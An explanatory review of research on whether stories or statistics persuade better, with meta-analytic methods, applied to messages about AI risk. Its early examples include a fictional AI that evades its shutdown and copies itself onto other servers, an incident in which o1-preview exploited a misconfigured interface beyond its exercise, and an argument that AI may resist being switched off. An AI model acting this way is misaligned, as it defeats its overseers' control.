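# Stories versus statistics as persuasion, the disputed vividness effect, and AI risk messages

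## Stories, statistics, arguments and vividness: what is compared and how effects are measured

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people think, feel and do. In a common experiment, researchers keep a message's conclusion fixed and vary the support for it. Some participants read about one person, others read figures that cover thousands, and everyone answers the same questions. Most of this work concerns health, consumer products and charity, but people who want to warn the public about artificial intelligence face the same choice of support. Blondé and Girandola (2016) note in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of the results of many studies), that communicators in many fields expect the vivid version of a message to be more persuasive. The experimental results are much less clear, partly because researchers use the same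 few words for different things.

### One claim in four forms

Take the claim that advanced AI could get out of human control. A writer could support it in any of these ways.

- A short story. Dan Whitlock's manager emails him to shut down the warehouse's scheduling program by six. The program can read the same inbox. Dan types the command, the screen reports success, and he drives home. Three weeks later a customer in Rotterdam rings to ask why the program is running on her servers.
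- A real incident. In 2024 OpenAI gave its model o1-preview a hacking exercise whose target machine had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a fresh copy of the target with a command that printed the answer.
- A survey figure. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent.
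- An argument. Developers are building systems that pursue goals over long tasks with little supervision. A system with almost any goal does better at it if nobody can switch the system off. Developers cannot yet check reliably which goals a system has picked up in training. So some future system may resist being switched off, and its developers may not see it coming.

The Whitlock passage is a narrative, or story, meaning an account of connected events that happen to particular characters, real or invented. Some researchers use stricter definitions. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, use one that requires a beginning, a middle and an end, a scene, characters, a conflict and a resolution. By that definition the Whitlock passage is a borderline case, because it has no resolution.

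The OpenAI incident is an anecdote, also known as an exemplar, which is a single case offered as an instance of something wider. An anecdote can be a full story, but many are too short to be one. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024), in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on...*, give the example of John, 54, a long-term smoker diagnosed with lung cancer, which has no plot. They note that other researchers call this kind of material anecdotal evidence, narrative evidence, exemplars, personal testimonials or identifiable lives. A search for only one of these terms will miss much of the literature.

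Statistical evidence is a numerical summary of many cases, such as a rate, a count or an average. Freling and colleagues (2014) likewise distinguish an anecdote, which is one instance, from a statistic, which summarises a series. In an experiment by the economist Thomas Graeber and colleagues, described in their 2023 column republished by the Japanese research institute RIETI, participants had to guess whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. The statistic summarised several reviews, while the story contained one review plus detail about it. The two messages therefore differed in how much evidence they held as well as in style, and a reader might reasonably give the statistic more weight.

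An argument is a set of stated reasons for a conclusion. It may contain no numbers or characters, as in the AI example, though a statistic can serve as one of its premises. Experiments often don't separate arguments from statistics. The "non-narrative" messages in Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis are texts that offer reasons and evidence for a claim, which could include a doctor's brochure or a school anti-drug lesson. If stories beat messages of that kind, it doesn't follow that they beat statistics or a bare chain of premises. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus make a related criticism of an earlier experiment on smoking, whose non-narrative message described the harms of smoking in detail and so may have been quite concrete itself.

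### Vividness is a separate property

Any of the four forms can be more or less vivid. Most researchers use the three-part definition that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave in 1980. Vivid information is emotionally interesting, it is concrete and easy to picture, and it is close to the audience in time, in space or through the senses. Nisbett and Ross also claimed that vivid information persuades better, but this is disputed. Researchers test the vivid version of a message against a plain version, called the pallid message.

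Stories tend to score high on all three components, but not every story is vivid. For example, a story might describe a committee that receives a safety report in March, defers it in April and approves the system in May after one member changes his vote. This story has characters, a sequence of events and a conflict, but hardly anyone will picture any of it.

Statistics can be vivid too. A writer can convey a 5 percent risk, without changing the number, by describing an aeroplane whose own engineers expect one flight in twenty to crash. A reviewer made a milder version of this point about Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus's work, noting that readers may find 25 percent concrete because it means one person in four. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus replied that statistics are still more abstract than single cases. That is probably true on average, but it doesn't tell us how abstract a particular message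 is.

*Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) contains a good example of a concrete argument. Its pallid message stated that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version made the same point with "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Both versions gave a reason for drinking less without telling a story.

In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, Baesler and Burgoon (1994) used four messages (a vivid story, a nonvivid story, a vivid statistic and a nonvivid statistic) to separate the effect of the story form from the effect of vividness. An experiment that compares only a vivid story with a nonvivid statistic cannot do this, because both properties change at once.

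"Vivid" also means different things in different papers. Blondé and Girandola counted 12 ways of manipulating vividness across the 43 experiments they pooled. Some researchers added a picture to a text, or replaced a scientific diagram with a photograph. Others swapped abstract words for concrete ones, added sound effects, or put in a testimonial or a case history. In one experiment both messages were stories, one personal and one impersonal. Three compared statistical evidence with narrative or anecdotal evidence, so the same experiment can count as a test of stories in one review and a test of vividness in another.

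The three components can also have different effects. Sherer and Rogers (1984), in *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, varied them separately in messages about problem drinking. Emotionally interesting information was highly effective in changing what readers intended to do, whereas concrete information was memorable and affected their beliefs. If that pattern is general, a vivid photograph and a vivid turn of phrase could affect people quite differently.

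The vivid messages may also not have seemed vivid to participants. Researchers can test this by asking participants to rate the message, which is called a manipulation check. Smith and Shaffer, citing a 1990 paper, report that most vividness studies had skipped this check. Blondé and Girandola write that every study in their pool passed one. These statements are slightly hard to reconcile, because ten of the pooled experiments date from before 1990, but the pool may have favoured more careful studies. When Smith and Shaffer ran the check themselves, readers rated the pallid message 6.40 on a nine-point vividness scale and the two vivid messages about 8, so the pallid message was only somewhat less vivid.

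### What a message can change

Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, define a belief as a judgment of how likely a thing is to have some property or outcome. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation. An intention is what a person says they will do, and behaviour is what an observer could see them do. Studies of risk messages also measure perceived risk, a person's sense of how large a danger is. The sample items below show how a survey on AI might measure each.

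| Outcome | Sample item |
| --- | --- |
| Belief | How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that an AI system will get out of its developers' control by 2050? |
| Perceived risk | How large a danger does advanced AI pose to you and your family? (very small to very large) |
| Attitude | Building more capable AI systems is... (very bad to very good) |
| Intention | I will write to my representative about AI safety in the next month. (strongly disagree to strongly agree) |
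| Behaviour | Have you written to your representative about AI safety in the past month? (yes or no; better still, a count of letters sent) |

A message can change one of these without changing the others. Lee and Albarracín cite a synthesis of meta-analyses that found an average correlation of only .17 between belief and behaviour, which means that differences in belief accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in behaviour. Someone who comes to believe that AI could escape control still has to decide that this is bad, that writing a letter would help, and that the letter is worth spending an evening on.

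For this reason, some meta-analysts do not combine the outcomes. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) analysed beliefs, attitude and intention separately in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) did the same for risk perception, attitude and behavioural intention in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*.

The labels are less reliable than the table suggests. Allen, Bruflat and colleagues (2000), in *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence*, measured "attitude" with five items, one of which was "I believe the message conclusion". Blondé and Girandola accepted measures of judgment and agreement as attitudes when a study had no closer measure.

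Perceived risk is the hardest of the five to measure, because it mixes a probability with a feeling. De Wit, Das and Vet (2008), in *What works best*, treated it as a step towards action and measured men's sense of their own risk of hepatitis B separately from their intention to get vaccinated. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, found that stories about single cases had their strongest effect on a risk question that involved no numbers, and that answers to this question best predicted what people intended to do. An experimenter who asks only for percentages could therefore miss much of a story's effect.

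### Effect sizes and pooling

Suppose two groups read different messages about AI and then rate their concern from 1 to 7. The story group averages 4.8 and the statistics group 4.5, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size d is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point scale.

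Other papers report r, the correlation between which message people received and how they answered. With two groups of equal size, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = .10 this gives 0.20 / √0.99 = 0.20 / 0.995, or about 0.201. For small effects, d is about twice r, so a reader who compares an r from one paper with a d from another without converting will think the effect reported as r is about half as large as it is.

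Most people find a d of 0.20 hard to interpret. It can be converted to the probability of superiority, a measure that Kim and colleagues (2022) trace to the statistician Jacob Cohen. This is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, it equals the area under the standard normal curve below d/√2. For d = 0.20, that is about 0.56, so the person from the higher-scoring group would score higher in about 56 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if the messages had worked equally well. For d = 0.80, which Cohen labelled large, the figure is only 71.

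A 95 percent confidence interval shows how uncertain a single estimate is by giving the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 people in each group, an observed d of 0.20 has an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.48, so the message that did better in the study might not be more persuasive. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29.

The other way to gain precision is to pool studies. According to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a meta-analyst usually takes a weighted average of the studies' effects. In the simplest version, each study's weight is 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision. The study with 1,000 people per group then gets ten times the weight of the one with 100.

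That version is easiest to interpret if every study estimates one common effect, which is hard to believe when one experiment adds a photograph to an advertisement and another tells a cancer patient's story. A random-effects model assumes instead that the true effects vary around an average. The analyst estimates their variance, τ² (tau squared), and changes each weight to 1/(SE² + τ²). This makes the weights more equal, because a large study estimates the effect of its own messages precisely but is still only one draw from a varied population. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, the larger study in the example counts only about 1.4 times as much as the smaller one.

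The pooled figure is then an average of different effects. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, found that none of the 44 medical reviews they examined that used the model correctly interpreted the result as an average. They recommend a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. In their invented example of a blood-pressure drug, where negative numbers indicate a benefit, the average effect is −0.33, with a confidence interval of −0.48 to −0.18. The prediction interval runs from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug works on average but may do nothing in some settings.

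Blondé and Girandola's result for attitudes should be read the same way. They found an average d of 0.31 in favour of vivid messages, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.43. But they attributed about 74 percent of the variation between studies to real differences in effect (this share is called I²), and single experiments ranged from −0.46 to 1.82. The narrow interval describes the average effect, so it would be unwise to use it to predict the effect of one particular message.

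### Compared with what?

An effect size describes a gap between two groups, so its meaning depends on what the comparison group read. In a rival-message design, the comparison group reads a different message for the same conclusion, and the result shows which message does better. In a no-message design, the comparison group reads nothing on the topic, and the result shows whether the message has any effect. Researchers also use unrelated messages as controls, or measure the same people before and after reading. Oschatz and Marker excluded no-message, unrelated-message and before-and-after comparisons from their meta-analysis and kept only comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message.

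The two designs can give results that look contradictory. If a story raises concern by 0.30 compared with no message and a statistic raises it by 0.25, the rival-message comparison gives a difference of 0.05. In that case both messages work, and the story works only slightly better than the statistic.

Allen and colleagues' experiment shows how much the measured effect of a story depends on the control. They wrote 15 messages in four versions each, with a story, with a statistic, with both or with neither, and gave them to 1,270 students. Average agreement was 17.58 for the statistical version, 17.32 for the story version and 17.22 for the version without evidence, with standard deviations of about 5. The story version therefore scored below the statistical version by a d of about 0.05 and above the version without evidence by about 0.02. The version without evidence still argues for the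 conclusion, so neither difference measures the effect of a story compared with no message. Graeber and colleagues' product experiment comes closer to that comparison, because each participant saw one product with a story, one with a statistic and one with no information.

An AI safety group with room for only one message on its front page needs studies that compare rival messages, such as a story and a statistic. If the group is still deciding whether to run a campaign, it needs studies that compare a message with no message, because comparing stories with statistics doesn't show whether either is better than nothing.

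## Pooled comparisons of stories with statistics

Meta-analysts who have pooled the experiments on stories and statistics disagree about which form does better.

*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) covers 17 meta-analyses of persuasion by stories, published between 1997 and 2023. But many meta-analysts compare stories with something other than statistics. In *The persuasive effects of narratives*, Ma and Nan (2025) examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories persuaded better than non-statistical controls, but the evidence was mixed on whether they persuaded better than statistics. One exception was medical decisions, where patients' stories helped more than statistics did.

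### What the meta-analyses found

In an early meta-analysis of stories against statistics, Mike Allen and R. W. Preiss (1997) pooled 15 investigations and reported a small advantage for statistics, with r = .101 (d of about 0.20). When Allen and colleagues described the result in 2000, they gave a smaller average of .074, from 16 comparisons with 1,836 participants. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed the 16 comparisons with a random-effects model and got .044, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.051 to .139.

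It isn't clear why the average fell from .101 to .074. The further drop to .044 probably comes from the more equal weights of the random-effects model. The interval matters more than the average. If all 16 comparisons estimated one common effect, 1,836 participants would be enough to estimate it to within about .05. O'Keefe and Hoeken's interval extends about .095 either way and includes zero. So the data that first suggested an advantage for statistics are also compatible with no average advantage, or with a slight one for stories.

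A much larger meta-analysis, published online in 2022, covered 50 studies with 65 comparisons and 13,113 participants, on topics from tanning beds and organ donation to carbon storage and food safety after radioactive contamination. The average difference was r = .016, with a confidence interval from −.014 to .045. Even at the upper end, d would be about 0.09, so a randomly chosen reader of the better message would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the other in fewer than 53 of 100 pairings.

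Stories and statistics also did not differ significantly when health messages and other messages were analyzed separately. Stories did have a significant advantage in health messages that urged prevention, and the result for health messages also depended on whether the participants were students. These findings need some caution because testing ten unrelated subdivisions of the data gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive at the usual significance threshold. The prevention result needs a separate test before anyone relies on it.

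Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* and reported that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the reader would be affected personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue didn't concern health, or the consequences fell on other people.

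The newest of these meta-analyses, by Choi and colleagues, covers only environmental messages. They found that stories raised perceived risk and behavioural intention, while statistics had a more conditional effect on attitude. Video strengthened the effect of stories on perceived risk, and a local frame strengthened the effect of statistics on attitude. This may be the most relevant meta-analysis for someone writing about AI, because climate change, like AI catastrophe, is a large shared danger that feels distant to many people. But writers on climate change can point to floods and wildfires that have already happened, and there is not yet an AI catastrophe to point to.

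### Does an average near zero mean no difference?

An average difference near zero could arise in two ways. Stories and statistics might be almost equally persuasive on every topic, in which case a communicator can choose whichever is cheaper to produce. Or stories might be clearly more persuasive on half the topics and clearly less persuasive on the rest. A communicator who always uses the same form would then choose the less persuasive one half the time, so it would be worth finding out which form works better on each topic.

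O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for Allen and Preiss's data helps to tell these apart. It runs from −.307 to .385, where positive numbers favour statistics, which implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about .16. If those effects follow a bell curve centred on .044, a new comparison would favour the statistic by r = .10 or more a little over a third of the time, and the story by that much just under a fifth of the time.

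Allen and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. They reported a variance of .029 among the 16 correlations. The samples averaged about 115 people, so chance would produce a variance of only about .009.

For the 2022 meta-analysis, the width of the confidence interval allows a rough calculation of the spread. In a random-effects model with k comparisons of n people each, the standard error of the average correlation is given by

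SE² ≈ (τ² + 1/(n − 3)) / k

Here SE is about .015 (roughly a quarter of the interval's width), k is 65 and n averages about 202. Solving for τ² gives about .01, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about .10. This is an upper limit, because the formula treats the studies as equal in size, when they ranged from 20 to 1,270 participants. With that spread, nearly all new comparisons would fall within about .2 of zero.

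So the second explanation is closer to the truth, although many of the effects that cancel are small. We can't tell from the spread in the results what produced it. It could be the topic or the audience, or some researchers may have written a good story and a dull statistic while others did the reverse.

O'Keefe and Hoeken take this last possibility seriously. They point out that a typical persuasion experiment uses only one message for each form. They compare this to studying sex differences by measuring one man and one woman. The study by Allen and colleagues, which used 15 messages, is an exception.

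Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, illustrate how much the particular messages can matter. They wanted pairs of equally good arguments, one a story and one statistical, so they asked people to rate several pairs before using them. In the weight-loss pair, the story scored higher on quality by a d of 0.57. In the banking, education and learning pairs, the statistical argument scored higher, by 0.27, 0.19 and 0.31, although none of these three differences was statistically significant. A d of 0.57 corresponds to an r of about .27, several times any of the pooled averages. The ratings can't show whether the weight-loss story was better written or whether people prefer stories on that subject. Clark and colleagues treated the difference as a confound and dropped the topic.

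In the statistical version of the banking pair, a man recommends a bank because it pays good interest and 80 percent of its customers are satisfied. In the story, he recommends it because a banker there patiently explained several loans to his friend and saved the friend thousands of dollars on a house. The two versions give different reasons for choosing the bank, so if readers of the story were keener to open an account, it might be because they care more about cheap loans than about other customers' satisfaction.

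### Why the results disagree

The pooled results disagree partly in appearance only. O'Keefe and Hoeken's interval for the 1997 data includes the 2022 average of .016, and the two analyses differ mainly in the amount of data and in how the analysts handled variation between studies. Individual experiments are also too small to give stable results. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message choices and found a median sample of 161, whereas a researcher needs 780 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true r of .10. With samples that small, we should expect one team to find stories more persuasive and the next to find them less persuasive, and a meta-analyst who includes a slightly different set of studies will get a slightly different average.

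Another part comes from combining outcomes. The 2022 meta-analysis had a single figure for persuasiveness, while Choi and colleagues kept the outcomes separate. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* reports that statistics do better on beliefs and stories do better on intentions. If so, the two effects would nearly cancel out in a combined figure. O'Keefe and Hoeken think this unlikely. They treat the outcomes as interchangeable because an earlier review by O'Keefe, of 2,062 effects across 13 message choices, found the same average differences whichever outcome researchers used.

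The medium and length of messages matter too. Choi and colleagues' finding about video suggests that pooling many filmed stories will give results more favourable to stories than pooling printed ones. They also found that longer messages had more influence on behavioural outcomes. Stories often need more words than statistics, so an experimenter who doesn't control length may mistake its effect for an effect of the story form. Allen and colleagues avoided this by making all four versions of each message about the same length.

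The disagreement about health is harder to explain. Freling and colleagues list a health issue among the conditions under which anecdotes beat statistics, but the 2022 meta-analysis, with a pool of about the same size, showed no significant difference for health messages overall. It did show an advantage for stories in prevention messages, which only partly fits Freling and colleagues' result. A message urging cancer screening involves a threat at least as severe as one about sunscreen, so if severity were what mattered, stories should do well in both.

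### Emotional engagement as an explanation

Freling and colleagues' result would be very useful for deciding when to use stories and when to use statistics, if it held up. Three of the researchers, Freling, Saini and Yang, had already presented the idea behind it, with experiments, in a 2014 working paper, *Involved but Inaccurate*.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, people who care about a decision think harder about it and give more weight to good evidence. A statistic is usually better evidence than an anecdote, so higher stakes should favor statistics. Freling, Saini and Yang argue that the effect of higher stakes depends on why people care. If they care because they feel vulnerable, meaning that the bad event seems likely to happen to them, the event feels close and concrete. An anecdote is also concrete, so it fits the situation better than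 an abstract number, and people rely on it more.

In the first experiment, 293 online participants imagined driving in a foreign city for a month and chose between two car insurers. Company A satisfied 90 percent of its customers and company B 65 percent, but a colleague who had used both had a bad experience only with A. Some participants read that the city ranked 2nd of 100 for accidents, and others read that it ranked 97th.

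The second experiment used two drugs for a stomach virus, one that worked for 85 percent of people and one that worked for 70 percent. A co-worker had found that the first did nothing for him and the second cured him. To vary vulnerability, the researchers told participants that either 62 or 2 of about 100 employees who had recently made the trip had caught the virus. The third and fourth experiments repeated the drug choice and added thinking style. Holistic thinkers attend to context and to how things relate, whereas analytic thinkers take things one at a time. The researchers measured thinking style with a questionnaire in the third experiment. In the fourth, they tried to induce it by having some participants search pictures for hidden images and others look at each picture as a whole.

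The table shows the percentage who followed the colleague's experience and chose the option with the worse statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Insurance | All | 38 | 50 |
| 2. Drugs | All | 27 | 42 |
| 3. Drugs | Holistic | 31 | 53 |
| 3. Drugs | Analytic | 44 | 45 |
| 4. Drugs | Holistic (induced) | 23 | 57 |
| 4. Drugs | Analytic (induced) | 29 | 31 |

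The first two experiments also included groups whose vulnerability was moderate. Asking these people to give reasons for their choice reduced the share who followed the anecdote from 49 to 36 percent for insurance and from 35 to 15 percent for the drugs. So caring more about a decision can make people either more or less likely to follow an anecdote, as Freling, Saini and Yang predicted.

The researchers also asked participants in the second experiment how engaged, worried and anxious they had felt. The average rose from 2.94 to 3.96 on a seven-point scale when vulnerability was high, and a statistical analysis suggested that this rise accounted for the greater use of the anecdote. This inference is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned vulnerability at random but only measured emotion, so something else about the anxious participants could have led them to use the anecdote.

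These experiments give the engagement account some support, but their results may not carry over to the experiments in the meta-analyses. Each participant saw an anecdote and a statistic that favored different options and had to choose between them. In a rival-message experiment, each participant sees only one form of evidence, and nothing contradicts it. Someone might side with the statistic when the two conflict and still find an anecdote more moving when each is presented alone.

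The effect is also more modest than the title of the 2020 paper suggests. Half of the high-vulnerability participants in the insurance experiment, and more than half in the second experiment, still went with the statistics. Analytic thinkers barely responded to vulnerability at all. (The working paper gives the increase for holistic thinkers in the fourth experiment as 22 points, although its own percentages, 23 and 57, are 34 points apart.)

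Vulnerability in these experiments also means the chance that something happens, and the virus caused only mild symptoms. The 2020 meta-analysis uses the severity of the threat, the topic and the person affected as its categories. *UTA study* (Booth, 2020), a news release from the university where two of the researchers work, describes the finding in terms of feelings, saying that people rely more on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable. Likelihood, severity and fear often occur together. For example, a patient who has just found a lump is frightened by a severe threat that may well be real. But the three don't always occur together, and AI catastrophe is one exception.

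### What the account predicts for AI catastrophe

Under this account, the severity of the threat clearly favours a story, because no threat is more severe than human extinction. The topic, however, favours a statistic, because loss of control over AI is not a health issue, though an AI-designed virus would be. The third condition, whether the danger affects oneself or others, is ambiguous. Extinction would affect the reader too, but a reader who expects it in 2150 will think of it as happening to other people.

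The low probability given for AI risk suggests that statistics would persuade many readers better than stories. The 5 percent median from the AI Impacts survey is much closer to the 2 in 100 in the low-vulnerability drug experiment than to the 62 in 100 in the high-vulnerability one.

Freling, Saini and Yang connect their account to construal level theory, according to which people think more abstractly about events that seem far off or unlikely. They cite a 2010 experiment by Ledgerwood, Wakslak and Wang in which greater distance in time led people to give more weight to aggregate information relative to one person's experience. This is another reason to expect that a reader who thinks of AI catastrophe as remote will respond better to the survey figure than to the story of Dan Whitlock and his scheduling program.

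So the account leads to opposite recommendations depending on which of its conditions we use, and it has no rule for combining them. One might multiply severity by probability, as in an expected-loss calculation, but people's worry may not follow that product, since someone can accept that a 5 percent chance of extinction is terrible and still feel little about it.

It would be more natural to judge engagement by how the reader feels, since emotion is supposed to determine which form persuades. The recommendation would then vary from person to person. An engineer who expects dangerous systems within three years and worries about her children should get a story, while her neighbour, who associates the subject with films, should get a statistic. A group with one front page would find this hard to apply. The policy also seems slightly odd, because the group probably wants to make the neighbour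 care, and a story might make the danger feel close to him. The account assumes that engagement is set before the message arrives, but if the message itself changes engagement, the reader's starting point may be a poor guide to which form will work.

Research on message choices in general also gives reason to doubt that a condition like engagement will settle whether to use stories or statistics. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 average effects, each for one message choice under one condition, such as a particular medium or type of audience. For 90 of them, the prediction interval included effects in both directions. Even when they took the condition with the largest average for each message choice, the median gain in r was only .06. Their search ended in November 2019, so it did not cover the engagement result. They also accept that subtler conditions might do better than the ones meta-analysts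 usually code.

An experiment could test the account on AI. Researchers would ask people how worried they are about AI, randomly give each a story or a statistic, and see whether the story is more persuasive among the worried and the statistic among the unworried. Worried people differ from others in many ways, such as how much they have read about AI, so it would be better to randomize closeness too, for example by setting the same scenario five years ahead for half the participants and fifty years ahead for the rest. Detecting an r of .10 would take 780 people in each half, or 1,560 in total, by O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures.

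## Whether statistics change beliefs and stories change intentions

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (2015), a meta-analysis by Zebregs, van den Putte, Neijens and de Graaf, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, whereas stories had more influence on intentions. The researchers advised health campaigners to choose their evidence based on which of these they want to change. A clinic would publish the rate of hepatitis B to teach people how common it is, but tell a patient's story to get them to book a vaccination.

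Zebregs and colleagues' three averages probably rest on few experiments. When several meta-analyses covered the same message choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken used the one with the most effect sizes, and if it analyzed outcomes separately, they used the outcome with the most. For statistics against stories, they used the 16 comparisons from 1997, even though Zebregs and colleagues' meta-analysis came out well before O'Keefe and Hoeken's search ended. This suggests that none of the three averages drew on more than 16 comparisons, although O'Keefe and Hoeken may have passed over the newer meta-analysis for another reason, such as missing data. If the averages do rest on so few comparisons, a handful of new experiments could change the pattern.

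### The matching explanation

Zebregs and colleagues explain their results by a match between the evidence and the outcome. Their explanation needs five premises, the last of which is mostly implicit:

1. Beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on cognitive responses, meaning what people think about a message.
2. Intentions depend more on affective responses, meaning what the message makes people feel.
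3. Statistics mainly produce thoughts.
4. Stories mainly produce feelings.
5. Evidence has most influence on an outcome that depends on the kind of response it produces.

If all five are true, they explain the pattern in the meta-analysis, but the pattern doesn't show that they are true, because averages for three outcomes don't measure the thoughts or feelings that led to those outcomes. *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?* (2022), a paper on vaccination stories, restates the explanation as two routes, an emotional one from stories to intentions and a cognitive one from statistics to beliefs and attitudes. It calls for experiments that measure both processes together.

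The premise about attitudes looks doubtful, because people often evaluate things by how they feel about them. Someone can know that flying is safe and useful and still dislike it. If attitudes are part thought and part feeling, the explanation predicts that stories and statistics will change them about equally, but Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics did better.

The premise about intentions conflicts with the theories that health psychologists most often use. According to the theory of reasoned action, which *Meta-analysis of the TRA and TPB* (2003) sets out, a person's intention to do something depends on two things:

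I = w₁A + w₂N

Here A is the person's attitude towards doing it, N is the subjective norm (roughly, whether people who matter to them think they should do it), and researchers estimate the weights w₁ and w₂ by regression. The attitude in turn comes from beliefs about consequences. In the usual form, each belief's strength b is multiplied by how good or bad the consequence seems, e, and the products are added up:

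A = Σ bᵢeᵢ

On this theory, it is unclear how a story could change beliefs and attitudes less than a statistic does and still change intentions more. Suppose that the weight on attitudes, w₁, is 0.5 and the weight on the subjective norm, w₂, is 0.3, with everything in standard deviations. If a statistic improves attitudes by 0.20 more than a story does, then with equal effects on the subjective norm it also raises intentions by 0.10 more. For the story to raise intentions by 0.10 more instead, it would have to raise the subjective norm by 0.67 more than the statistic does, since 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.20 is about 0.10. Differences between message forms are rarely that large. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the median of the average effects was an r of .10, or a d of about 0.20.

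Attitudes seem to affect intentions, not just correlate with them. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, Sheeran, Maki and colleagues (2015) pooled 193 experimental tests in which researchers had changed people's attitudes, norms or self-efficacy (their confidence that they can do the thing). Changes in attitudes led to changes in intention of d = 0.50 on average. They concluded that correlational studies exaggerate the size of the effect.

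Two other explanations could account for the finding without the claim that intentions are especially emotional. First, a story about a nervous man who walks into a clinic and is out again in ten minutes could raise a reader's self-efficacy, which an infection rate would not. Changes in self-efficacy also produced changes in intention of d = 0.50. Second, the experiments may have measured the wrong attitude. A reader's view of the hepatitis B vaccine in general is different from their view of getting vaccinated themselves this month, and only the second view appears in the equation. A statistic could improve the general view more, while a story could improve the personal one more.

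Matching a message to its intended outcome might not help, even if the rest of the explanation were right. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025), a chapter on messages aimed at beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, warns that people who already hold a conflicting view may find matching content disagreeable or threatening, and may then argue against it. For example, a parent who believes that a vaccine is dangerous might dispute a safety statistic, however well it fits the aim of changing beliefs. In the second experiment of *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?*, readers' earlier hesitancy about vaccines predicted their attitudes after reading, but the story format did not.

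### Experiments with several outcomes

Each experiment in a meta-analysis may measure only one or two outcomes, so the averages for beliefs and intentions can come from different experiments. The split between them could then result from which topics researchers paired with which outcomes. For example, suppose statistics beat stories by r = .10 on policy topics and lose by .10 on personal health topics, whichever outcome is measured. If eight of ten comparisons on beliefs concern policy and the other two concern personal health, the average for beliefs is 0.8 × .10 − 0.2 × .10 = .06 in favour of statistics. If those proportions are reversed for intentions, the average is .06 in favour of stories. A meta-analyst would find a split even though the outcome made no difference, and advice to use statistics to change beliefs and stories to change intentions would be wrong.

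An experiment that measures beliefs and intentions in the same people avoids this problem, because the topic and the messages stay the same for both measures. If the split is real, the statistic should change beliefs more than the story does, but change intentions less.

In *What works best*, de Wit, Das and Vet divided 118 men who have sex with men, a group at higher risk of hepatitis B, among four conditions. Men who received the story had both the highest sense of personal risk and the strongest intention to get vaccinated. Perceived risk also statistically accounted for the message's effect on intention. The story seems to have made men more inclined to get vaccinated by convincing them that they were at risk, which looks like a change in belief.

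The experiment had only about 30 men in each condition, so a comparison between two conditions is uncertain by about half a standard deviation either way. The researchers also didn't assign perceived risk at random, so some other effect of the story could have raised both measures.

De Wit and colleagues explain the result differently from Zebregs and colleagues. A message about health risk threatens beliefs that people care about, such as the belief that they look after themselves, so they process it defensively. De Wit and colleagues propose that stories provoke less defensiveness. On their account, the statistic persuades less because readers react to it emotionally, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that statistics mainly produce thoughts.

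*Persuasive Effects of Message Framing and Narrative Format on Promoting COVID-19 Vaccination*, an experiment with Chinese college students, also linked a story's effect on intention to beliefs. The effect worked partly through how severe the students thought the disease was and what they saw as the benefits and drawbacks of vaccination. It did not work through how susceptible they felt, which is the closest of the four measures to the personal risk in the hepatitis B experiment. The two experiments therefore differ on which belief matters, but in both the story changed people's intentions at least partly by changing their beliefs. The COVID-19 experiment compared the story with a non-narrative text, so it doesn't show that a statistic would have changed those beliefs less.

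Other experiments have not found this split. Zebregs's doctoral thesis, *Is it how we tell them about alcohol?* (2016), notes that most earlier studies of message format used college students, and it studies pupils in lower secondary education instead. A Dutch summary of experiments on alcohol and tobacco education for such pupils, *Gezondheidsvoorlichting over alcohol en tabak aan laaggeletterde adolescenten*, reports no effects on intention. Stories and informational texts gave largely identical results, and adding testimonials from other adolescents to the informational texts made no difference.

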